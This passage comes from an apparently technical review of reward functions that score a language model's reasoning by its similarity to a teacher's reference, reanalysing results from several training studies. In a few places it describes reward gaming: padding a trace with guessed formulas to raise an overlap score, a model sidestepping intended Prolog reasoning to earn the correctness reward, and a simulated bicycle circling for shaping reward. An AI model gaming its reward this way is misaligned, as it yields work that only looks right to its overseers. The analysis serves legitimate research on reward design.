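This is partly because people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. When Frias held word overlap equal, the two best of nine encoder setups ranked the paraphrase above the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, so their embeddings contain much of the relevant information. The deployed filter's encoder stayed near chance on the broader version of this test. But a training algorithm does not hold overlap equal. It compares whatever the model writes, which may well be a near-copy with an error and a correct solution in different words.

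The same comparison can be made under the DTW reward with a four-step reference. The first rollout copies three steps and reverses the fourth. If the reversed step has the same cosine as the study-drug pair, its distance is 0.28, and the rollout's reward is exp(−0.28/4) = 0.93. The second rollout correctly restates all four steps, each at a cosine of 0.9, or a distance of 0.447, so its reward is exp(−0.447) = 0.64. The second rollout would need an average cosine above 0.997 to earn a higher reward than the first.

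A better encoder would narrow the gap. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a version of all-mpnet-base-v2 trained further to separate sentences from their negations. Its effect on a similarity reward would depend on whether the errors in reasoning traces resemble the negations it was trained on.

### The reference gets the highest score

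Every score in the previous section reaches its maximum when the rollout reproduces the reference's units, including any that contain errors. Suppose the teacher had written the flawed pen solution, with 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 8. A student that copied it would score 1, while one that corrected both calculations would score 0.89 with words as the units and 0 with whole equations.

How much this matters depends on how often the teacher is wrong. Li and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, which answers 90.2% of their MATH test questions correctly but only 59.1% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If it does about as well on the training questions and nobody removes its failures, about four in ten of the science references lead to a wrong answer. On those questions, the similarity reward conflicts with the outcome reward. Li and colleagues list their assumption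 that the teacher's reasoning is reliable as a limitation.

Gulluk and Gevaert build their references from steps that two models generate and a third checks. The search discards steps the checker marks as wrong and continues until it reaches the correct answer or runs out of attempts. This removes many errors but leaves in true steps that are irrelevant. In their example, the question is whether a heart looks normal in size, and one of the ten reference steps is that the bones of the chest are also visible. DTW has to pair that step with something in the student's reasoning, so a student that leaves it out normally scores lower than one that repeats it.

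A pure similarity reward gives a student no credit for correcting an error or for finding a better solution than the teacher's, so it does nothing to preserve either improvement during training.

### Length

The DTW reward treats short and long traces differently. If every possible pairing of steps has the same distance d, the cheapest path is the one with the fewest pairs. That number is the length of the longer trace. For m reference steps and n generated steps,

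reward = exp(−d · max(m, n) / m)

With four reference steps and a distance of 0.447 for every pair, the rewards are as follows.

| Generated steps | Pairs on the path | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.17 |

The final answer counts as a step, so the two-step trace is one sentence of reasoning and an answer, yet it gets the same reward as the full four-step solution. An eight-step trace would need to halve its average distance to match that reward, which means raising the cosine from 0.9 to 0.975.

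Equal distances are a simplification. One sentence can rarely be as close to three different steps as three separate sentences would be, so a short trace usually scores somewhat worse on distance. But the formula has no separate penalty for leaving steps out, while a student that checks its result or tries a second method usually gets a lower reward for the extra sentences.

The LCS score also penalizes extra units, but it leaves room for guessing. Let k be the length of the LCS, and N the combined length of the two traces, so that the score is 2k/N. Adding a unit that lengthens the LCS with probability q changes the expected score to 2(k + q)/(N + 1). This is higher than before whenever

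q > k/N

or in other words, whenever the chance of a match is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.6, it pays to add any formula with a better than 30% chance of matching, whether or not the student has derived it. A useful check that the teacher didn't write down has almost no chance of matching and lowers the score.

### Adding a reward for the right answer

Leaving the format aside, a reward that combines similarity with correctness has the form

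r = correct + λ · similarity

where "correct" is 1 or 0, similarity lies between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight. If λ is below 1, any right answer outscores any wrong one, because the worst right answer gets 1 and the best wrong answer gets λ. At λ = 1, the weight that Gulluk and Gevaert and Lee and colleagues use, a wrong answer can at most tie.

This protects the order of right and wrong answers, but not the direction of training, since GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a group of four has three right answers with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a wrong one with 0.9. The rewards are 1.45, 1.45, 1.05 and 0.45, and their mean is 1.10. The third answer is right but falls below the mean, so its advantage is −0.12 and training makes it less probable. In general, a right answer gets a negative advantage when

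λ · (average similarity − its similarity) > share of wrong answers

This happens more easily as a model gets more questions right. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same effect for a penalty on length. When 15 of 16 responses are right, some correct responses that are longer than average can get negative advantages.

### When the weight cancels out

In a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, GRPO cancels the weight. To see why, let c be the outcome reward the answers share, and let s̄ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of their similarities. The mean reward is c + λs̄ and its standard deviation is λσ, so the advantage is

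A = (c + λs − c − λs̄) / (λσ) = (s − s̄) / σ

The outcome reward cancels because every rollout receives it, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that any constant cancels in the same way. The weight also cancels, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) published the same derivation for a different bonus, computed from the probabilities a model assigns to its own text. They limited the bonus to 0.05, while the reward gap between answers that agreed with the majority and answers that didn't was at least 1.95. In unanimous groups, the bonus still produced advantages of normal size. Their derivation includes the constant, 0.000001, that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Because of this constant, lowering λ does eventually reduce the advantages, but only when λ is extremely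 small. If the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ would have to fall to 0.00001 to halve them.

Such groups are common. In the MATH run that Yu and colleagues logged, more than half of the groups had identical outcome rewards. Li and colleagues use groups of four and divide by the group's standard deviation. Before training, one of their student models, Qwen3-4B, correctly answers 88.1% of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If it had the same 88.1% chance of answering each training question correctly, all four answers would be correct in 0.881⁴, or 60%, of its groups. Because some questions are harder than others, the share at that average accuracy would be higher. In all of these groups, only resemblance to the teacher would determine the direction of training.

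Dividing by the spread also magnifies noise, such as a gap of 0.01 between two equally good solutions that differ only in wording. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyzes this effect for noisy, graded rewards. In its experiments with a learned reward for open-ended writing, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the output.

One remedy is Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The advantage in a uniform group is then λ(s − s̄), so λ scales it as intended. For similarities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the largest advantage is 0.10 at λ = 0.5 and 0.01 at λ = 0.05, whereas GRPO gives 1.41 in both cases.

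*APR* (2026) derives the cancellation for a length penalty and uses a different remedy, DAPO, an algorithm that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. With a similarity reward, this would also discard the groups where a graded signal was supposed to help.

### Trading accuracy for resemblance

Even if the weight works as intended, the combined reward can favor a less accurate model. A model's average reward is its accuracy plus λ times its average similarity. At λ = 0.5, a model with an accuracy of 0.80 and an average similarity of 0.50 gets 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05, while a model with an accuracy of 0.75 and an average similarity of 0.62 gets 0.75 + 0.31 = 1.06.

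This is compatible with every right answer outscoring every wrong one. Training shifts a model toward certain ways of solving problems, and the teacher's way may be harder for a small model to carry out than its own. The student then makes more mistakes, but all its answers look more like the teacher's. The exchange pays when

gain in similarity > loss of accuracy / λ

At λ = 0.5, the average reward rises despite a 5-point loss of accuracy if similarity rises by more than 10 points. At λ = 0.1, similarity would have to rise by more than 50 points. A small λ therefore protects accuracy well if the algorithm maximizes the average reward. GRPO weakens that protection because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, this division cancels λ, and the update pushes the model toward the teacher's style at full strength.

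Designers can also give the bonus only to right answers. If right answers have the same average similarity as wrong ones, the model with 0.80 accuracy now receives 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00 and the other 0.75 × 1.31 = 0.98, so the more accurate model gets the higher reward. Gwak and Ritter similarly restrict their bonus to answers that agree with the majority. But a group with no right answers gets no signal, as with a plain outcome reward.

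### What reward shaping theory guarantees

Researchers were adding rewards to guide learning, and finding that this could go wrong, long before language models existed. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) describe a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add a reward without changing which behavior is best. The method assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state the learner can be in. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

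F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Riding toward the goal earns a bonus, riding away costs the same amount, and a full circle earns nothing.

Over a whole episode, the changes add up to the final potential minus the initial one. In tasks that end, the final potential must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The total is then −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt from the same starting point, so adding it doesn't change how those attempts rank, even if the potential is a poor guide.

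For a reasoning trace, the state is the text so far, and the potential could be λ times that text's similarity to the reference. Suppose one rollout's similarity rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, while another's rises to 0.1 and stays there. Under potential-based shaping, the first rollout gains 0.3λ three times and loses 0.9λ at the end. The second gains 0.1λ and loses 0.1λ at the end, so both rollouts total zero.

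A similarity reward isn't subtracted later, so the first rollout keeps 0.9λ and the second keeps 0.1λ. This difference can change which rollout gets the higher total reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about one-time milestone bonuses, which can alter a learner's preferences even though it can't collect them repeatedly.

Adding the term that cancels the shaping reward would not make the method work in ordinary GRPO, because each rollout gets a single total, and two totals of zero don't distinguish one rollout from another. Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps or tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes using the potential this way, to spread information about the outcome over the tokens of a response without changing the final objective.

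A reward without this guarantee may still be harmless. Ng and colleagues show that other added rewards may lead to worse behavior unless one assumes more about the task. If λ is below 1 and the model can answer every question correctly, the best policy under the combined reward still does so, because right answers always earn more than wrong ones. However, the combined reward changes which right answers are best and how imperfect models rank. Potential-based shaping would keep the model with 0.80 accuracy ahead of the one with 0.75. A reward based on similarity alone has neither the shaping guarantee nor a higher reward for every right answer, and its best policy is only as accurate as the reference.

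### The case for an imperfect signal

The main argument for similarity rewards is that they still give a signal when every answer in a group is wrong. A rollout that follows the reference for five of six steps and errs on the last is a better starting point than one that errs immediately, and a similarity reward can score it higher. This helps as long as the wrong answers that most resemble the reference are also closer to being right. The risk is also lower in such a group because no right answer can be scored below a wrong one, although the habits that training reinforces there can carry over to other questions.

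*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) tested such a signal in simulated robot control, replacing the task's own rewards in recorded data with closeness to a single expert demonstration. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a simple version that compares states at the same stage of the movement scored 107.9, against 103.7 with the true rewards. On another it scored 87.7, against 94.7. When the robots had to learn by trial and error instead of from recordings, rewards that ignored the order of events led to little or no progress.

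The comparison with reasoning has limits. A robot that moves through the same positions as the expert is already doing much of the task, but the step "subtract 5 from both sides" is wrong even though its wording is close to the reference.

Better accuracy after training doesn't prove that a bonus favors better reasoning. Gwak and Ritter tested two bonuses on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training it on 30 competition problems without reference answers. One bonus favored text the model was confident about, and the other favored a particular pattern of rises and falls in its uncertainty. The bonuses raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.03 and 2.08 percentage points. Before training, Gwak and Ritter had also used the score behind each bonus to pick among correct solutions, and had another model judge the reasoning without knowing how it was chosen. Compared with random picks,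 solutions chosen by the confidence score won 13.2 percentage points more often than they lost, while those chosen by the other score lost 7.7 points more often than they won.

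## Training experiments that compare text, actions or code with a reference

Deng and colleagues' Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions one step at a time, rewarding each step for its similarity to the stronger model's corresponding step.

### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

The training data are 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Each solution is a list of numbered steps with titles, such as "2. Coprime Pairs". Deng and colleagues dropped solutions in any other format. A solution with five steps becomes four exercises, one for each step except the last. In each exercise, the student is given the problem and the expert's earlier steps and has to write the next one. Also giving the student the title of that step improved the results further.

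The student model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Block matching scores only the steps the student writes, not the private monologue before each step, and there is no separate reward for a correct final answer.

In SRL, Deng and colleagues also discard any group whose scores have a standard deviation below a threshold, because GRPO magnifies even tiny differences between scores. They sample new groups until the batch is full. Without this filter, the average score after training was 24.7, almost the same as the starting model's 24.6.

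The tests were three high-school competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) and a problem set called Minerva Math. On all four, Deng and colleagues used greedy decoding, which produces one answer per question by always choosing the most probable next token. On the competitions, they also sampled 32 answers per question and averaged the results. Their overall average covers all seven scores, so each competition counts twice. The table separates the two kinds of score.

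| Training | Competitions, 32 samples | Competitions, greedy | Minerva Math | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.4 | 23.3 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's final solutions | 15.0 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 23.5 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 23.5 | 25.3 | 34.9 | 25.9 |
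| Step-wise similarity (SRL) | 23.9 | 26.7 | 36.4 | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 24.7 | 29.2 | 36.4 | 28.3 |

The seven scores for SRL actually average 26.9, not 27.6. This reduces its lead over whole-solution similarity from 1.7 points to 1.0.

### A gain that rests on a few questions

With sampled answers, SRL scores only 0.4 points above the outcome reward and 1.5 above the starting model. Most of its advantage comes from greedy decoding, where the score on each question depends on a single answer. Each AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. SRL raised the number of correct greedy answers on the two AIMEs from six to nine out of 60, which accounts for 1.4 of the 2.3 points gained in the average. On AIME 2025, correct greedy answers rose from two to four, while the sampled score fell from 7.5 to 7.1.

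AIME scores can also rise by a few points without a meaningful reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model trained on random rewards gained 2.7 points on AIME 2024 in 50 training steps, from 11.3 to 14.0, then fell to 12.3 by step 100. SRL's sampled gain on the same competition was also 2.7 points, from 10.5 to 13.2.

The difference from fine-tuning is much larger. Whole-solution similarity averages 25.9 and fine-tuning on the final solutions averages 16.3, although both use the same kind of reference text. The gap is almost as wide with sampled answers. On these problems, giving the model partial credit for its own attempts did much less harm than training it to copy. But the outcome reward also left the model about where it started, so most of the lead over fine-tuning comes from avoiding damage rather than from improving the model.

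SRL also prepared the model better for outcome training than fine-tuning did. SRL followed by an outcome reward reached 28.3, while fine-tuning followed by an outcome reward reached 17.4. This supports the idea that a similarity reward can help a model start learning from problems it almost never solves, although the combined run also had more training than a run with either reward alone.

None of this shows whether the reasoning improved. Deng and colleagues found that SRL did not noticeably change the length of the solutions, and they attribute the gain to better planning and reasoning. The similar length rules out longer solutions as the cause of the gain, but it doesn't show whether the steps are valid. They also give examples in which a model that had outcome training as well as SRL plans ahead, reconsiders or checks its work. In one, it solves 3x > 2x + 1, finds that x must be greater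 than 1, and substitutes x = 2 to confirm the answer. They do not report how often such checks occur or how many steps are correct.

They say the method works only if the student already follows instructions well enough to produce relevant steps in the right format, and some of its attempts earn a good score. Otherwise the similarity reward has the same problem as an outcome reward on questions that are too hard.

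### Commands and patches

Deng and colleagues also applied SRL to software repair, where each step is a command, such as a search of a code repository. They split 5,000 successful repair sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 steps and trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on them.

They tested the model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A problem counts as solved if the repaired program passes its tests. The table gives the percentage solved both when the model received the files that needed repair and when the system had to find them first.

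| Model | Files given | Files not given |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| SWE-Gym-7B (fine-tuned) | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| SRL | 14.8 | 8.6 |

When given the files, the SRL model solved 45 more problems than the starting model, a much clearer gain than three AIME questions. The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker because SWE-Gym-7B learned from different data, so the difference may come partly from the Claude sessions rather than from the reward. Deng and colleagues consider the comparison fair because both models were trained from the same starting model.

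In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on the history of open-source projects, including reported problems, earlier versions of the code and the changes that developers made. They rewarded the model for how similar its finished repair was to the developer's, instead of comparing each command. They wanted the model to recover the developer's reasoning, but the reward compares only the repairs.

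Running the program would be a more direct test of a repair, but it requires a separate software environment for each project. According to Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, this has limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 problems. They therefore trained their own models by comparing each proposed patch (a set of changes to the code) with a human one:

- A patch that matches the human one exactly gets 1.
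- A patch that leaves the code unchanged gets 0.
- A patch that the software cannot parse gets −1.
- For any other patch, a 72-billion-parameter model judges whether the two are similar in meaning, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes".

Wang and colleagues compared this semantic reward with a lexical one, which replaces the judge with a measure of textual similarity. They also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to zero. The table gives the percentage of SWE-Bench problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved, averaged over four attempts. In the second results column, the model worked from the four files a search ranked most relevant, which may not include all the right ones.

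| Reward | Right files given | Files from search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Lexical | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Lexical, zero below 0.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Semantic | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Semantic, zero below 0.5 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while semantic scores remain useful at low values. This is plausible, since two correct repairs can share very little text. But the cutoff improved the lexical results by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, and 0.2 points is one problem out of 500. A stronger test would be to run the patches that score below 0.5 and count how many work.

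Training with any of the four rewards did better than no training, especially when the files came from a search. In the complete training program, the stage with the semantic reward raised the share of problems solved by 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points in three models. That stage also introduced longer inputs, which may account for part of the gain. Still, in both studies, training with a reward computed without running the code increased the number of working repairs.

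### Programs that resemble the reference

*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) tested what similarity to a reference adds when the reward already includes correctness. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and a reasoning engine derives the answer from them. If a model puts its whole argument into the program, a reader can inspect every fact and rule behind the answer.

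In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,750 grade-school word problems, each with a reference Prolog program. The first reward scored whether the result was correct, whether the program used Prolog syntax and whether the output followed the required format. The second also scored the embedding similarity between the model's program and the reference, and the overlap in their predicate names, which label facts and rules. The rewards were compared using four prompts, each with either one attempt per problem or up to 20, stopping at the first attempt that produced a number.

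Mellgren and colleagues measured accuracy, similarity to the reference and what they call structural validity. A program is structurally valid if it defines at least one predicate besides the one that returns the answer and contains at least one arithmetic constraint. This is a minimal test of whether the model uses Prolog for more than the last calculation, and passing it does not establish that the reasoning is correct. Each cell gives the score without the similarity rewards, then with them.

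| Prompt and attempts | Accuracy | Similarity | Structural validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, one | 77.9 → 80.3 | 3.2 → 17.6 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Basic, up to 20 | 85.3 → 84.5 | 2.1 → 20.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Structured, one | 85.3 → 73.6 | 5.6 → 29.1 | 1.1 → 3.2 |
| Structured, up to 20 | 89.9 → 84.5 | 8.3 → 32.0 | 1.6 → 3.2 |
| Declarative, one | 34.4 → 33.1 | 31.2 → 33.3 | 49.6 → 46.4 |
| Declarative, up to 20 | 66.9 → 73.6 | 59.7 → 62.1 | 94.7 → 92.5 |
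| Reflective, one | 74.4 → 79.7 | 1.6 → 4.5 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Reflective, up to 20 | 88.5 → 88.3 | 2.9 → 2.9 | 1.3 → 0.3 |

Similarity rose in seven of the eight settings, but accuracy fell in five and rose in three. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, since the validation set has 375 problems. The 11.7-point drop with the structured prompt is too large to explain that way, but it comes from a single training run.

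With the structured prompt and up to 20 attempts, the programs' similarity to the references nearly quadrupled, but their structural validity barely changed. The programs did not do much more of the reasoning in Prolog, and only 3.2% passed the structural test.

A third reward gave credit for structure directly and penalized programs that simply stated the answer. With the same prompt and number of attempts, structural validity rose to 89.6%, and accuracy was 83.7%. The setup also changed several other things, including how the weights shifted during training, so the result does not isolate the effect of the structure reward.

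Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and how well a person can audit the program. Their most accurate model worked out the problem in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the final calculation. They regard this as gaming the correctness reward, and present the similarity and structure rewards as an attempted remedy. But their example of the lower accuracy is the declarative prompt, which requires a named predicate for every number. Without any similarity reward, this prompt produced 94.7% structural validity but only 66.9% accuracy with up to 20 attempts, so much of the trade-off comes from the prompt.

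Fine-tuning on the reference programs gave a similar result. With the structured prompt and one attempt, 64.3% of the fine-tuned model's programs passed the structural test, but only 21.6% of its answers were right.

### Words from a trace or facts from a path

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* compares two references for the same question. One is a full reasoning trace by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Jaccard index compares with the student's trace. The other is the path of medical facts from which a program generated the question. A path might link a symptom to a disease and the disease to a drug. The path reward depends on coverage, the share of the words in the path's entity names that appear in the student's trace:

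path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two words match, up to a maximum of 1.5

A penalty then lowers the reward if the trace is repetitive. Because coverage counts only entities, filler and unusual phrasing do not lower the reward unless they are repetitive, whereas both lower the Jaccard index. But coverage also does not depend on how the trace connects the entities, so "the drug treats the disease" and "the drug causes the disease" get the same reward.

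The paper first trained an 8-billion-parameter model without prior fine-tuning, always including a reward for the right answer. Before training, the model answered 64.98% of 3,675 test questions correctly. The table gives its accuracy after training.

| Training questions | Answer reward only | With word overlap | With path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36 | 68.03 | 67.51 |
| 10,000 | 67.56 | 65.74 | 64.24 |
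| 24,660 | 70.18 | 65.77 | 68.41 |

Word overlap did slightly better than path coverage in the two smaller runs and worse in the largest. The answer reward alone did best in every run. The paper attributes the weakness of word overlap to the model imitating the reference's style, but these accuracy figures do not show what the model was imitating.

The paper used GRPO groups of only two rollouts per question, which may have made both extra rewards more disruptive. If each rollout has a 65% chance of being right, both are right or both are wrong at least 54% of the time. In those pairs, the extra reward alone determines the direction of training.

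The evidence for path coverage comes mainly from experiments in which the model was first fine-tuned on 19,660 examples and then trained with GRPO on another 5,000.

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Path coverage only | 79.29 |
| Answer, +1 or 0 | 79.46 |
| Answer, +0.1 or −1 | 79.54 |
| Path coverage and answer, +1 or 0 | 68.03 |
| Path coverage and answer, +0.1 or −1 | 82.20 |
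| Path coverage, word overlap, answer and formatting | 55.21 |

The best combination beat the answer reward alone by 2.7 points. Path coverage worked best after fine-tuning, but the paper reports no run at that stage that used word overlap without path coverage, so it does not compare the two directly there. The run with all the rewards did very badly, but any one of them, or their combination, could be responsible.

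The two runs that combined path coverage with an answer reward ended 14 points apart in accuracy, which is hard to explain. A right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one in the first run and 1.1 points more in the second. In a group of two, only the order of the rewards matters. If the runs used the published formulas, the two rewards would rank a pair differently only when the wrong answer's path reward was between 1.0 and 1.1 points higher than the right answer's, so training should have been almost the same. Instead, accuracy was 68.03% in one run and 82.20% in the other. Without path coverage, the same two answer rewards gave 79.46% and 79.54%. If runs with nearly identical rewards can differ by 14 points, the gaps of 0.5 to 2.6 points between word overlap and path coverage are weak evidence that either is better.

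## Training experiments that align reasoning steps with a teacher's

Three studies reward a student for how well its whole sequence of reasoning steps aligns with a reference. Gulluk and Gevaert align sentence embeddings using dynamic time warping (DTW). In SPEAR, Li and colleagues align extracted formulas or phrases using the longest common subsequence (LCS). Lee and colleagues align activity labels and call their reward TACReward. In their main experiments, all three add the similarity score to a reward for the correct answer, so the score's contribution has to be judged against training with the answer reward alone.

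| Reward | Students | Source of the references | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | An image-and-text model with 3 billion parameters | Two other image-and-text models, checked by DeepSeek-R1 | Six collections of medical image questions |
| SPEAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mathematics, science and everyday knowledge |
| TACReward | Qwen-based models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepMath-103k, a large set of mathematics problems |

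### How much accuracy the rewards added

Gulluk and Gevaert fine-tuned their student on the references, then trained it with GRPO under three different rewards. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Fine-tuning only | Format reward | Format and answer | Format, answer and DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 0.514 | 0.643 | 0.664 | 0.710 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.613 | 0.641 |
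| VQA-RAD | 0.578 | 0.546 | 0.665 | 0.676 |
| SLAKE | 0.761 | 0.716 | 0.771 | 0.817 |
| VQA-MED | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| OmniMed-VQA | 0.510 | 0.410 | 0.522 | 0.557 |
| Mean | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.659 | 0.689 |

The paper's summary compares accuracies of 0.598 and 0.689, a gain of 0.091. The outcome reward accounts for 0.061 of this gain and DTW for the other 0.030. DTW raised accuracy on all six tests, by 0.011 to 0.046. The smallest gain, on VQA-RAD, is within the ±0.012 the paper reports for that score.

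The format column shows how much these scores can change for reasons unrelated to matching the teacher's reasoning. The format reward depends only on whether the model puts its reasoning and answer in the right tags. It left the mean almost unchanged, but raised accuracy on PathVQA by 0.129 and lowered it on OmniMed-VQA by 0.100. Both changes are more than twice as large as DTW's biggest gain.

Part of DTW's contribution may also come from the answers rather than the reasoning. The aligned sequence ends with the final answer, and DTW always pairs the last elements of the two traces. An answer that fails the exact match but means nearly the same thing, such as "kidney" instead of "renal", therefore gets some credit. With a ten-step reference, an answer at a distance of 1 from the correct one lowers the reward by about 10%, which can decide the ranking in a GRPO group whose traces are otherwise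 similar. Leaving the answer out of the alignment would show how much of the 0.030 comes from the reasoning steps.

SPEAR's gains are smaller than the full medical gain but similar to the part of it that came from DTW. Li and colleagues trained two students with each of three algorithms (GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO) and evaluated them on four tests. Adding SPEAR to the outcome reward improved results in all 24 comparisons, with average gains of 1.9 to 2.3 percentage points for each combination of student and algorithm.

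| Test | Questions | Gain in points | Gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.5 to 2.7 | 20 to 35 |
| MATH | 500 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 10 to 14 |
| GPQA | 198 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 3 to 7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,220 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 13 to 17 |

Answering a few more GPQA questions correctly would mean little by itself. The consistency across the 24 comparisons is more convincing, although they are not independent because they share tests, student models and reference rationales.

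Li and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs but give no measure of spread. The scores look more like results from single runs, because all 22 student scores on MATH correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 500. For an average of three runs, that number would be whole only about a third of the time.

Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 240 steps with each of four algorithms (PPO, GRPO, RLOO and GSPO), both with and without TACReward. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others, and GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits how far an update can shift the probability of a whole response rather than of each token. They tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks but left MATH-500 and AIME 2024 out of the average because the student may already have seen those problems.

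They report that adding TACReward to GSPO raised the average score from 17.2 to 32.5, or by 89%. But the two averages aren't comparable, because 17.2 covers five benchmarks and 32.5 covers all seven. The next table gives both averages recalculated from the individual scores, first without TACReward and then with it.

| Algorithm | Five benchmarks | Seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.4 | 24.3 |
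| PPO | 22.3 → 20.8 | 23.5 → 23.8 |
| RLOO | 20.4 → 21.6 | 24.2 → 25.5 |
| GRPO | 19.9 → 22.5 | 24.3 → 27.0 |
| GSPO | 17.2 → 30.7 | 22.5 → 32.5 |

The corrected gain with GSPO is 79% on five benchmarks and 45% on seven. It is still the largest in any of the three studies, but more than half of the five-benchmark gain comes from the 2025 Korean college entrance test, where the number of correct answers to 30 mathematics questions rose from 5 to 16. The increase on Minerva Math, from 19.9% to 37.1%, is more reliable because that test has 272 questions.

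The run without TACReward was also unusually poor. Its scores equal the starting model's on four of the seven benchmarks and are lower on the other three, so training with GSPO seems to have hardly improved the model. Lee and colleagues suggest that TACReward suits GSPO because both treat a response as a single unit. But the outcome reward is also one number per response, and with that reward GSPO did worse on the five benchmarks than the other three algorithms. With those three, TACReward changed the five-benchmark average by between −1.4 and +2.5 points.

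In longer runs of 3,000 steps, Lee and colleagues trained two student models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The average score across five benchmarks rose from 40.8 to 52.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 32.2 to 33.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. They compared these results with models that other groups had trained in other ways, not with a GSPO run of the same length without TACReward, so the larger model's substantial improvement could come mostly from GSPO, the training data or the length of the run.

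### Which parts of the reward matter

Li and colleagues also trained the Llama student with GRPO after removing or replacing parts of their reward. The weight λ on the similarity score is 0.5 unless the table gives another value.

| Reward | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.80 | 25.75 |
| Full SPEAR reward | 30.60 | 31.82 |
| No answer reward | 25.40 | 26.77 |
| No similarity reward (λ = 0) | 28.40 | 29.80 |
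| λ = 0.25 | 29.40 | 30.30 |
| λ = 0.75 | 29.00 | 32.32 |
| λ = 1 | 28.40 | 30.81 |
| LCS on raw tokens | 28.40 | 29.29 |
| Extracted units, order ignored | 28.20 | 29.80 |
| Words such as "however" and "thus" as units | 28.60 | 28.28 |

The third row is the closest of the three studies' results to a test of similarity alone. Without the outcome reward, the student got seven fewer MATH questions and two more GPQA questions right than before training. Both changes are small, so resemblance to the teacher neither helped nor harmed this student much. With the outcome reward alone (the λ = 0 row), the student gained eight questions on each test. Deng and colleagues saw a modest gain from similarity alone, but their student only had to write one step at a time.

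The gain from the similarity score also disappears if the score ignores order or compares raw tokens. On MATH, these versions score the same as λ = 0 or one question lower. This supports the idea that a useful score must compare the right units and account for their order. However, the gains are small, with the full reward beating λ = 0 by 11 questions on MATH and 4 on GPQA.

The best weight λ differs between the tests, and the gain on MATH disappears at λ = 1. Li and colleagues chose λ using 5% of the training data, which for GPQA is about 17 questions, too few to tell the weights apart. These results may not apply to the other two studies, which use a weight of 1 on different scores.

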